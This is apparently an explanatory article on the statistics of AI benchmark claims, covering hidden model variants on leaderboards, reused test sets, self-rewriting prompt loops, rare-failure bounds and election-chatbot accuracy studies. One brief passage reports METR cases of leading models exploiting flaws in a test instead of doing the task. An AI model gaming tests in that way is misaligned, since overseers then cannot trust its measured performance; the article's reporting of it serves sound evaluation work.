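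A company that tests 27 variants and releases the best will probably release a better model than one that picks at random. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model, for example, scored 1097 and 1059, and some of that gap may reflect a difference in quality. But luck also contributes to the winner's published score, and readers can't tell how much.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

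### How many hidden variants can a lead withstand?

An outside auditor can't count the hidden variants, but can calculate how many it would take to undermine a published lead. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, do this with a sensitivity curve. They compare the curve to Rosenthal's file-drawer number, the number of unpublished null results needed to overturn a published finding.

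Suppose a company tests k variants and publishes the best. The auditor wants to know whether any of them truly beats a particular rival. Luck is most likely to produce a large lead when all k variants are exactly as good as the rival, since a worse variant would need more luck. Let z be the published lead divided by its standard error, and let r be the correlation between the variants' leads over the rival. The chance of a lead at least this large from luck alone is then

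p = E[ 1 − Φ( (z − √r × G) / √(1 − r) )^k ].

G is a standard normal draw for the luck that all the variants share, and E averages over G. The kth power is the probability that none of the variants reaches the published lead. The auditor calculates r from the correlation between the variants' scores and the correlation of those scores with the rival's score.

For each assumed correlation between the variants' scores, the curve gives the largest k that keeps p at or below 5%. If it gives 17 at a correlation of 0.56, the lead stays significant at the 5% level with up to 17 hidden variants, provided every pair has at least that correlation. Even the least similar pair has to meet this condition, because one unusual variant among many near-copies adds another chance of a high score by luck. The curve does not estimate how many variants the company tested.

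Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 pairs of neighboring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not significant at the 5% level, even before any correction for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Hidden search is a secondary problem for these claims because the data could not separate the models in the first place. Neighbors are the closest comparisons on a leaderboard, though, so the result doesn't cast doubt on differences between models that are far apart.

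The claim for first place was one of the three exceptions, with a lead of 2.61 standard errors. It would hold with up to 11 hidden variants with no assumption about correlation, and with up to 13 to 17 if the correlation was at least 0.42 to 0.56. There is no record of how many variants this developer tried. If it tried 27, as Meta did on the Arena, the claim would hold only if the correlation was at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs.

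The right correlation is hard to determine even when the variants are public. For five fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model, it was 0.90 when the researchers pooled all the items from two benchmarks but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores, which is closer to how the leaderboard ranks models. The average gives 1,319 math problems the same weight as MMLU's 14,042 questions, so the math problems accounted for 91% of its sampling variance, and the five versions were less alike on them. When the researchers treated each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a cluster, the correlation rose to 0.92, so whether a claim survives can depend on an assumption about clustering.

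The guarantee also requires a fixed set of variants, so it doesn't cover a developer who builds the next variant in response to benchmark results.

### Why a reused test set gives away its answers

Doing that is called adaptive reuse, which means the developer chooses the next analysis or model change based on earlier results on the same items. It can do much more damage than testing a long list of candidates fixed in advance.

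Take a test with 4,000 yes-or-no questions. If someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, the best set will score about 52.6%. Anyone who can see the scores can do better with an attack described by Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*:

1. Submit 1,000 sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

The final submission will score about 61% on these questions and 50% on any others. Each kept set is right slightly more than half the time on these questions, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The overstatement grows with the square root of the number of submissions under this attack, whereas it grows very slowly with a fixed list.

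An honest developer who keeps every change that raises the score is doing the same thing more slowly. Even if the developer never looks at a test question, the scores still reveal something about the answers.

The holder of the test items can limit the damage from reuse by revealing less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if the earlier results had only N possible outcomes, a claim chosen in response to them has at most N times its usual chance of passing falsely. Suppose the holder of a replication split has tested three claims and announced only "pass" or "fail" each time. There are eight possible sequences, so testing the fourth claim at 0.05 / 8 ≈ 0.6% keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5%. If the holder had announced the exact number of errors on 350 items each time, there would be 351³ ≈ 43 million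 possible sequences, and the bound would be useless.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' main method, Thresholdout, is for an analyst who can use a training set freely but can reach the held-out set only through a program. When the analyst wants to check a number, such as a model's error rate, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the number on both sets.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training result.
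3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out result with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so no single held-out item has much influence on what the analyst sees. When the two sets agree, the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out items. The analyst can therefore run a very large number of checks, as long as few of them use any of the budget.

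The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method for competitions, is simpler. A team sees a new score only if its submission beats its previous best by a set margin; otherwise the leaderboard shows the old score again. One version automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference. In a simulated attack that submitted random guesses on 4,000 labels, scores on an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, but the Ladder's bias was no larger than it would be for the same number of submissions fixed in advance.

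That protection assumes one account per team. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. A company that submits variants under several private names would weaken the Ladder in the same way.

The formal guarantees also require far more items than most AI benchmarks have. Suppose an evaluator wants 95% confidence that 100 results are all within 10 points of the truth. A standard bound requires about 415 items for a fixed list. The published bound for the Ladder, which guarantees the accuracy of only the best score so far, requires tens of thousands, and the bound for Thresholdout with a budget of ten requires about 14 million. These are worst-case bounds, so both methods may work well with much less data, but an evaluator with a few hundred items can't rely on the proofs.

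### How much overfitting happened in practice?

Reusing held-out items distorts results less than the theory might suggest, at least on large test sets. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Teams could see their scores on 3,600 photos during the contest, while another 8,400 determined the final ranking. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the 3,600 photos than on the 8,400, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the difference could have been due to chance. Replacing Kaggle's scoring with the Ladder hardly changed the ranking.

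Two larger studies from 2019 reached similar conclusions. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, which the researchers attributed to slightly harder images rather than overfitting. Models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and their leads grew, whereas overfitting should have shrunk them.

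Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason reuse often does little harm is that people who check only whether their latest submission clearly beats their previous best are, in effect, following the Ladder's rule. Reuse also does less harm when the held-out set is large. With 3,600 right-or-wrong items, the standard error is under 1 point, so there is little luck to exploit. With 16 items and a 30% error rate, it is about 11 points.

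### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Software that improves prompts automatically often reuses a small test set many times. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model reads its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The system scores all four on a fixed set of selection items and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. They also measured accuracy on 600 held-out questions that this process didn't use.

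The preregistered study used two small Qwen models and three tasks: classifying questions (TREC), identifying what bank customers want (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). It tested four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each. With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the held-out items, depending on the combination. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

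On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points during the run while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. This is partly because most rewrites do harm. In the exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements, so many of those that scored well were lucky.

The problem was just as serious when the starting instruction was already good. The table shows a newer Qwen model's apparent and real gains in that situation. It also includes GEPA, a separate prompt optimizer, restarted from its own best result. All gains are in percentage points.

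| Method | Task | Apparent gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Apparent gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewriting | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Self-rewriting | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Using more selection items made the reported results more accurate but didn't always produce a better instruction. In the preregistered runs, going from 16 items to 256 raised the smaller model's held-out gain on TREC from 13.7 points to 24.2, but made no detectable difference on GSM8K. When GEPA started from a simple program, its held-out gains also did not grow with the number of items. With the same number of model calls, GEPA could try many more prompts when the set was small.

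One remedy is to split the selection items within the process. The system picks the best rewrite on one half and adopts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. With 16 items, final held-out accuracy was 1.6 ± 1.2 points lower with this split than when the system simply adopted the top scorer (p = 0.19). The difference is too uncertain to show that the split does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. With eight items in each half, the second half will often fail to confirm a real improvement of a few points. The system also reused the same 16 items throughout the run, so the confirming items were unseen only in the first round.

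Requiring a statistically significant improvement was worse. On TREC, it reduced the two models' final gains by 7.4 and 12.3 points because the system rejected too many useful rewrites.

Hu and Tang let the process run and separately scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items that had played no part in selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The check took 128 model answers, compared with 1,280 for the search. The remaining error is still as large as many of the gains, and measuring an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred items. The check also works only once. If the developer dislikes the result, resumes the search and checks again on the same 64 items, those items have become part of the selection.

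The study used short instructions and fairly small models, and did not cover coding or agents.

### Testing an update on the items that chose the old model

Developers often pick the best of several models, train an update to it, and then need to know whether the update is better. The usual advice is to test both models on new items. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves that under certain conditions developers can safely reuse the items they used to pick the old model.

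Suppose the old model's true accuracy is 70% but it won with a score of 73%. An update that is no better might share some of that luck and score 71% on the same items. It will then look 2 points worse than the old model, although the two are equally good. In general,

measured gain − true gain = update's luck − old model's luck.

The old model's luck counts against the update, so a useless update is less likely to pass.

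An average bias in the safe direction does not guarantee a low rate of false passes, so Chen and Li use an exact test. They count the questions the update fixes and the questions it breaks, and ignore the rest. If the update is no better, a changed answer is no more likely to be a fix than a break. The p-value is therefore the chance of getting at least as many heads as there were fixes when flipping a fair coin once for each changed answer. With 15 fixes and 5 breaks, the p-value is about 0.02 and the update passes at the 5% level, but with 14 fixes and 6 breaks it is about 0.06 and the update fails.

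Selecting the old model only makes this test stricter. It was selected because it got unusually many of these questions right, which leaves fewer wrong answers for the new model to fix and more right answers for it to break.

The proof has five conditions:

- The items are independent draws from one population, so questions that share a passage or template don't qualify.
- Selection and the later test use the same right-or-wrong scoring.
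- The old model was the top scorer, and a fixed rule broke any ties.
- The developer settled how to train each possible update before seeing results on the selection items.
- The 5% limit applies to a single update. False passes can accumulate over a series of them.

The fourth condition excludes a developer who reads the failures and trains the model to fix them, because the update could benefit from luck on the same items. It also excludes the self-rewriting systems, which choose among several new versions by their scores on the reused items.

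Reusing the held-out items lets the developer reuse the old model's answers too. With a budget of 256 new answers, the developer can compare the models on 256 old items but only 128 new ones, because both models must answer each new item. However, the old model's luck on the reused items lowered the measured gain by 1.1 to 1.8 points on average in the researchers' experiments.

These effects roughly cancelled out. In 48 trials on Banking77, half the updates came from sound training and half from training designed to cause damage. The test on old items accepted 22 of the 24 sound updates, and the test on new items accepted 21. Neither accepted any of the damaging updates. The resulting accuracy was 0.23 points higher with reused items (95% interval −0.90 to 1.36). In a second set of trials, on word inflection, it was 0.22 points lower with reused items.

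The evidence therefore doesn't show that reusing items leads to better decisions than a fresh test, but reuse can require fewer answers. On Banking77, stopping once the remaining answers could no longer change the decision would have saved 96 of the 256 answers on average, compared with 48 for the test on new items. A developer who also wants to know how much the update improved the model still needs new items, because the old ones tend to understate the gain.

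### Who should hold the replication items?

Whoever keeps the held-out items should gain nothing from a particular result. Fafchamps and Labonne gave this job to a third party, and some AI benchmarks already have a similar arrangement. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the benchmark measures and the evidence that it does so.

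NIST keeps the images for its tests of face-recognition software secret, but it publishes its methods and detailed results and has no commercial stake in which company wins. Scale AI also keeps the test sets for its SEAL leaderboards private, but it sells training data to AI developers. Its clients' training data could resemble its tests, and outsiders can't check because they can't see the test items.

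Private items can leak even if the holder is careful. When an evaluator tests a commercial model over the internet, every question goes to the developer's servers, where the developer could record it and later train on it. Scale AI tries to deal with this by excluding models that may already have seen the questions. For a replication split, the safest approach is to keep the items away from the model until the exploratory stage is over and the claims are fixed.

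The holder should also log every use, because a reader can judge a claim very differently knowing that it was the ninth tested on the same items rather than the first. Yang and Chen similarly suggest that leaderboards ask developers how many candidates they had and request a record showing that they fixed the set of candidates before seeing any benchmark results. A declared number alone wouldn't prove that they fixed the set beforehand.

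### How often should they be replaced?

Replacing items according to how much people have learned from them makes more sense than replacing them on a fixed schedule. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model a related problem, in which developers work out which tasks an evaluator uses and concentrate on those at the expense of others. If tasks are never replaced, their bound on the harm reaches half its maximum once the number of tasks revealed over all rounds equals the number that exist. With 400 tasks, that takes 25 rounds if the evaluator reveals 16 each time, and 100 rounds if it reveals four. But revealing fewer tasks makes each round's score noisier.

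Evaluators can reveal more of a benchmark's tasks if they update them more often. In simulations based on MMLU-Pro, the worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, which is how many public benchmarks operate. The simulations don't provide an update schedule for real benchmarks, because nobody has measured how quickly developers learn or how quickly evaluators can fill gaps in a benchmark. Renewal can be slow in practice. HELM, a public benchmark collection from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

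A stricter rule would move replication items to the discovery split once a developer has changed a model, or an evaluator has changed a claim, because of results on them. These items can still help find new weaknesses, but they can no longer provide an independent test of the revised model or claim. If each test of a slice needs 350 unused items, a private pool of 2,100 suitable items is enough for six tests.

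## Which capability and safety claims need confirmation?

An evaluator whose unused items will cover only six tests has to choose which claims to spend them on. Some claims need none. If a model has once written working instructions for something dangerous, and an expert has checked them, then the model can do it, however long the search for that output took. Other claims need much more:

| Claim | What would confirm it |
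|---|---|
| The model can produce a certain dangerous output | One verified example |
| It does so at a certain rate | Fresh prompts from the population that the claim covers |
| It does worse on one topic or for one group of users | A replication split, or new items for that slice |
| It never fails in a certain way | Enough independent trials to rule out any rate that would matter |
| It can reach a certain score with good prompting | The best prompt's score on items that played no part in tuning |

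Claims about a single topic or group most need a replication split, because there are so many topics and groups in which to search for a gap. Most of these subsets are large enough to confirm only a very large gap, so it makes sense to save the unused items for gaps that would change a decision. If the evaluator planned the comparison before seeing any results, no split is necessary.

### From one bad output to a rate

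Mistakes by an automatic judge weaken the claim that a failure can occur, but a long search doesn't. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs, a search through 10,000 of them will produce about ten false flags. Someone with the right expertise has to read a flagged output before it counts as an example of the failure.

Rates are much easier to exaggerate. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of getting a dangerous answer on any attempt. One run will produce about ten dangerous answers. An evaluator might collect those ten prompts as "prompts that break the model", since the model's failure rate on them was 100% in that run, but on a second run it will be about 1%. The rate over all 1,000 prompts isn't inflated if the report counts them all. It may still be a poor guide to ordinary use if red-teamers (people hired to attack the model) wrote the prompts.

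METR, an organization that tests AI models, has described cases of leading models exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, treats these cases as examples of what happened under particular conditions, not as estimates of how common the behavior is.

The survey also points out that an attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If a safety report gives only one of these figures, the same model could look safe or unsafe depending on which one it gives, so Ulurmak and Kurban want evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance and report it.

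### How many clean trials show that a failure is rare?

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that n clean trials leave open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Zero failures in 300 trials therefore still allows a rate of about 1%. Ruling out lower rates quickly gets expensive:

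| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on how many people use the model. In a million relevant conversations, a 1% rate means 10,000 failures and a 0.01% rate means 100.

Repeating the same prompts doesn't necessarily add independent trials. If an evaluator asks 30 questions ten times each, and the model always answers a given question the same way, the 300 trials count as 30 and the limit rises to 9.5%. Consistency varies between tasks. NIST compared two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about formal logic, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered repeated table questions more consistently than repeated logic questions, but their results varied more from one table question to the next. For tasks like the table questions, an evaluator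 should mostly add new questions. For tasks like the logic questions, repeating a question may also reveal failures that a single run missed.

Missed failures also weaken the evidence. If the judge catches only 80% of dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% after 300 trials with none flagged.

Selection can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 3% on each of 20 slices of 50 prompts. Each slice has a 22% chance of showing no failures, so about four of the 20 will show none. An evaluator could easily report one of these as a topic on which the model never fails. For a slice with no failures that the evaluator chose beforehand, the formula gives an upper limit of 5.8% on the failure rate. With a Bonferroni correction for all 20 slices, the limit is 11.3%.

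### The most a model can do

Testing a claim about a model's maximum ability requires searching through prompts, since people who want to misuse the model will search too. But the best prompt's score is still partly luck. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of hard biology tasks with its default prompt and 58% with the best of 100 prompts, and that this best prompt then solves 52% of a large set of new tasks. About 6 of the 18 points gained were luck, and the other 12 were real ability that the default prompt did not bring out.

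The evaluator should report the best prompt's score, 52%. The average score of the 100 prompts would understate the danger, because an attacker would use the best one. The 52% is a lower bound, since someone may later find a better prompt. For the same reason, a low score is weak evidence that a model can't do something unless the evaluator tried hard to get a high one.

The NAAIMES guide recommends splitting the items three ways for this kind of search. The evaluator experiments freely on two to five items, tunes prompts and settings on 70% to 80%, and uses the remaining 20% to 30% once, for the final score. The guide calls tuning on the items used for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes".

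With 500 tasks, that leaves 100 to 150 for the final score, which gives a 95% interval of 8 to 10 points either side of 52%. This may be good enough for an overall score, but 20 equal slices would have only five to eight final tasks each. According to the guide, the percentages are a rule of thumb and the number of items usually matters more.

Evaluators also sometimes give a model several attempts at each task and count only the best. If the task is to write a program that passes thorough tests, one success in ten attempts shows real ability. But on a four-option question, random guessing gets at least one right answer in ten attempts 94% of the time.

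### When is an unconfirmed hazard worth acting on?

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but a safety evaluator may care about one slice far more than the average. In the earlier example, one slice is really 20 points worse than average, but shrinkage reduces its estimated gap to about 5.5 points. If the other 19 slices are no worse than the model's overall error rate, shrinkage reduces the typical estimation error across all 20 slices from 6.5 points to 3.7, but raises it for the dangerous slice from 6.5 points to 14.6. A developer who investigates only gaps above 10 points would probably ignore that slice.

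The assumptions behind that shrinkage also give a more useful number, the chance that the slice's true gap is large. If the slice measures 20 points worse, they imply about a 9% chance that its true gap is more than 10 points. The real chance is probably higher, because a bell curve doesn't account for the occasional extreme slice. Whether 9% is enough to act on depends on how harmful it would be to miss a large gap, compared with acting on a small one.

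Suppose a chatbot seems to give unsafe advice about drug doses. Ignoring the problem will cost 100 units if it is real. Blocking all questions about doses will cost 8 units in useful answers lost, whether or not the problem is real. The developer could also block the questions temporarily and test the finding on new items, at a cost of 2 units, then lift the block if the finding doesn't replicate. The test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. If q is the chance that the problem is real, the expected cost of testing is

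2 + q × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 100) + (1 − q) × (0.05 × 8).

| Chance that the problem is real | Do nothing | Block permanently | Block temporarily and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 30.0 | 8.0 | 10.2 |

If there is a 10% chance that the problem is real, it is best to act before the finding is confirmed, but only temporarily. At 30%, the test isn't worth running, because the developer should keep the block whatever the result. The test misses one real problem in five, so a failed replication would still leave an 8% chance that the problem was real. A larger test with 95% power would change that, because a failed replication would leave only a 2% chance and the developer could lift the block. The expected cost of testing would fall to about 6 units, plus the cost of the extra items.

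The argument for acting early gets weaker as false alarms accumulate. A developer who permanently blocked the worst-looking topic after each of 50 evaluations would lose 400 units of useful answers. If most of those topics were no worse than the rest, users would lose help they needed with no gain in safety. Staff might also stop taking the alarms seriously. A developer also can't estimate q without knowing how many slices the evaluator examined.

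### What does official guidance ask for?

In January 2026, NIST announced a voluntary draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks and analyzing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, evaluators following it would report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims. That would improve many reports, although an ordinary interval around the worst of 20 slices will still be centered too high.

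The NAAIMES guide comes closer to recommending that evaluators report how many configurations they tried. Under its guidance, evaluators should record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. They should also keep full logs, report uncertainty, and document whether the model's safeguards were on. A reader could use those records to count the configurations behind a top score.

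But the guide doesn't cover the interpretation of results, which is when an evaluator is most likely to look for slices where the model does badly. It also leaves out red-teaming and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and many safety claims rest on those tests. For risk assessment it suggests worst-case statistics, which are a sensible choice, but selection inflates them more than other figures.

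Reporting often falls short of even the basic advice. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In their own survey, they found no broad safety-testing protocol that evaluators applied consistently across the leading models. Organizations differ in how many attack attempts they allow, which judges they use and what they report, so a lower failure rate in one company's report may only reflect an easier test.

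PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. If someone finds a weakness by searching the results, the evaluator will still need a second set of unseen data to confirm it.

### Seven chatbots and the US midterms

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, answer voters' questions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, summarizes 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's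 answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

One wrong deadline, checked against the official rules, would be enough to show that these services can mislead voters. The 13.9% figure covers every service in the sample, so it needs no winner's-curse correction, but it does need a margin of error. The announcement gives neither a margin of error nor the number of answers in the October sample.

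Claude's figure needs more care because it is the highest of seven. If all seven services had a true error rate of 13.9% and each answered 20 questions, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one got seven or more wrong. With 50 questions each, the chance that at least one got 17 or more wrong would be about 0.2%. Given the size of the whole project, the October sample was probably large enough to rule out this kind of luck. But states set most voting rules, so answers about several races in the same state may depend on the same few facts, and the effective sample could be much smaller than the number of answers.

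The Spanish-language result is closer to a planned comparison. In September the researchers added Spanish versions of four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The services refused, returned an error or gave no answer for 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The 18-point gap is large, but it comes from at most 12 combinations of question and state, so it might not hold for other questions or states.

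A test like this can also miss the product that voters use. Researchers often send questions directly to a model through a developer interface, while the public app may add web searches, extra instructions or safeguards. VOA reported that Meta raised this objection to a 2024 study in which 51% of chatbots' answers to election questions were inaccurate, and said its public product would have given more accurate answers.

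Asking the same questions again through the public app is a good way to test that objection. If the error rates are similar, the interface probably isn't the cause. Showing that they are similar takes many answers, though. With 100 independent answers from each interface and an error rate of about one in three, the 95% interval for the difference extends 13 points either side, so the observed rates could match even if the true rate dropped from 33% to 20%. The second run would also repeat any fault in the questions or the marking, since neither has changed.

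New questions from a separate team are a stronger check. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a different study, which found that nearly a third of the voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. This supports the general claim that bad answers are common, but it can't confirm the 13.9% figure or the ranking of the services, because an incomplete answer isn't necessarily wrong.

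States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) collected 497 answers in a preliminary round and 402 new ones in its main round. An evaluator with two such rounds could search for weak topics in the first and test those topics in the second. Differences between users complicate all of these studies. In Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, MIT researchers studying the subject said it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about chatbots' accuracy or bias on elections, and that they were still working out how to analyze their data rigorously.

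### A specimen report entry

An evaluator can give readers most of what they need in a short table. This one uses the long-lookup weakness from the controlled audit by Repantis and colleagues. The gaps, counts and pass rule come from that audit. The intervals and corrected estimate are rough calculations that assume each half had about 40 questions with long lookup chains and 40 with short ones.

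| | |
|---|---|
| Claim | Claude Haiku 4.5 makes more errors when finding a code takes three table lookups instead of one |
| Items | 160 questions, 80 for discovery and 80 for replication |
| Search size | 10 properties, defined before anyone examined the errors |
| Discovery estimate | 67 points more errors (95% interval about 52 to 82) |
| Corrected estimate | About 66 points |
| Pass rule | Same direction, and a gap of at least 10 points |
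| Replication result | 48 points more errors (95% interval about 30 to 66); passed |
| Scope | This model and this type of question |

The correction is small because the runner-up was 12 points behind. The gap still fell by 19 points in replication, but that drop is only about 1.6 standard errors. Chance in the two halves could easily produce it, so it doesn't mean the correction was wrong. A reader who wants a single figure for the weakness should use 48 points, and one planning for the worst should use the top of the interval. If nobody has tried to replicate a finding, the evaluator should keep its row in the table and write "not attempted".
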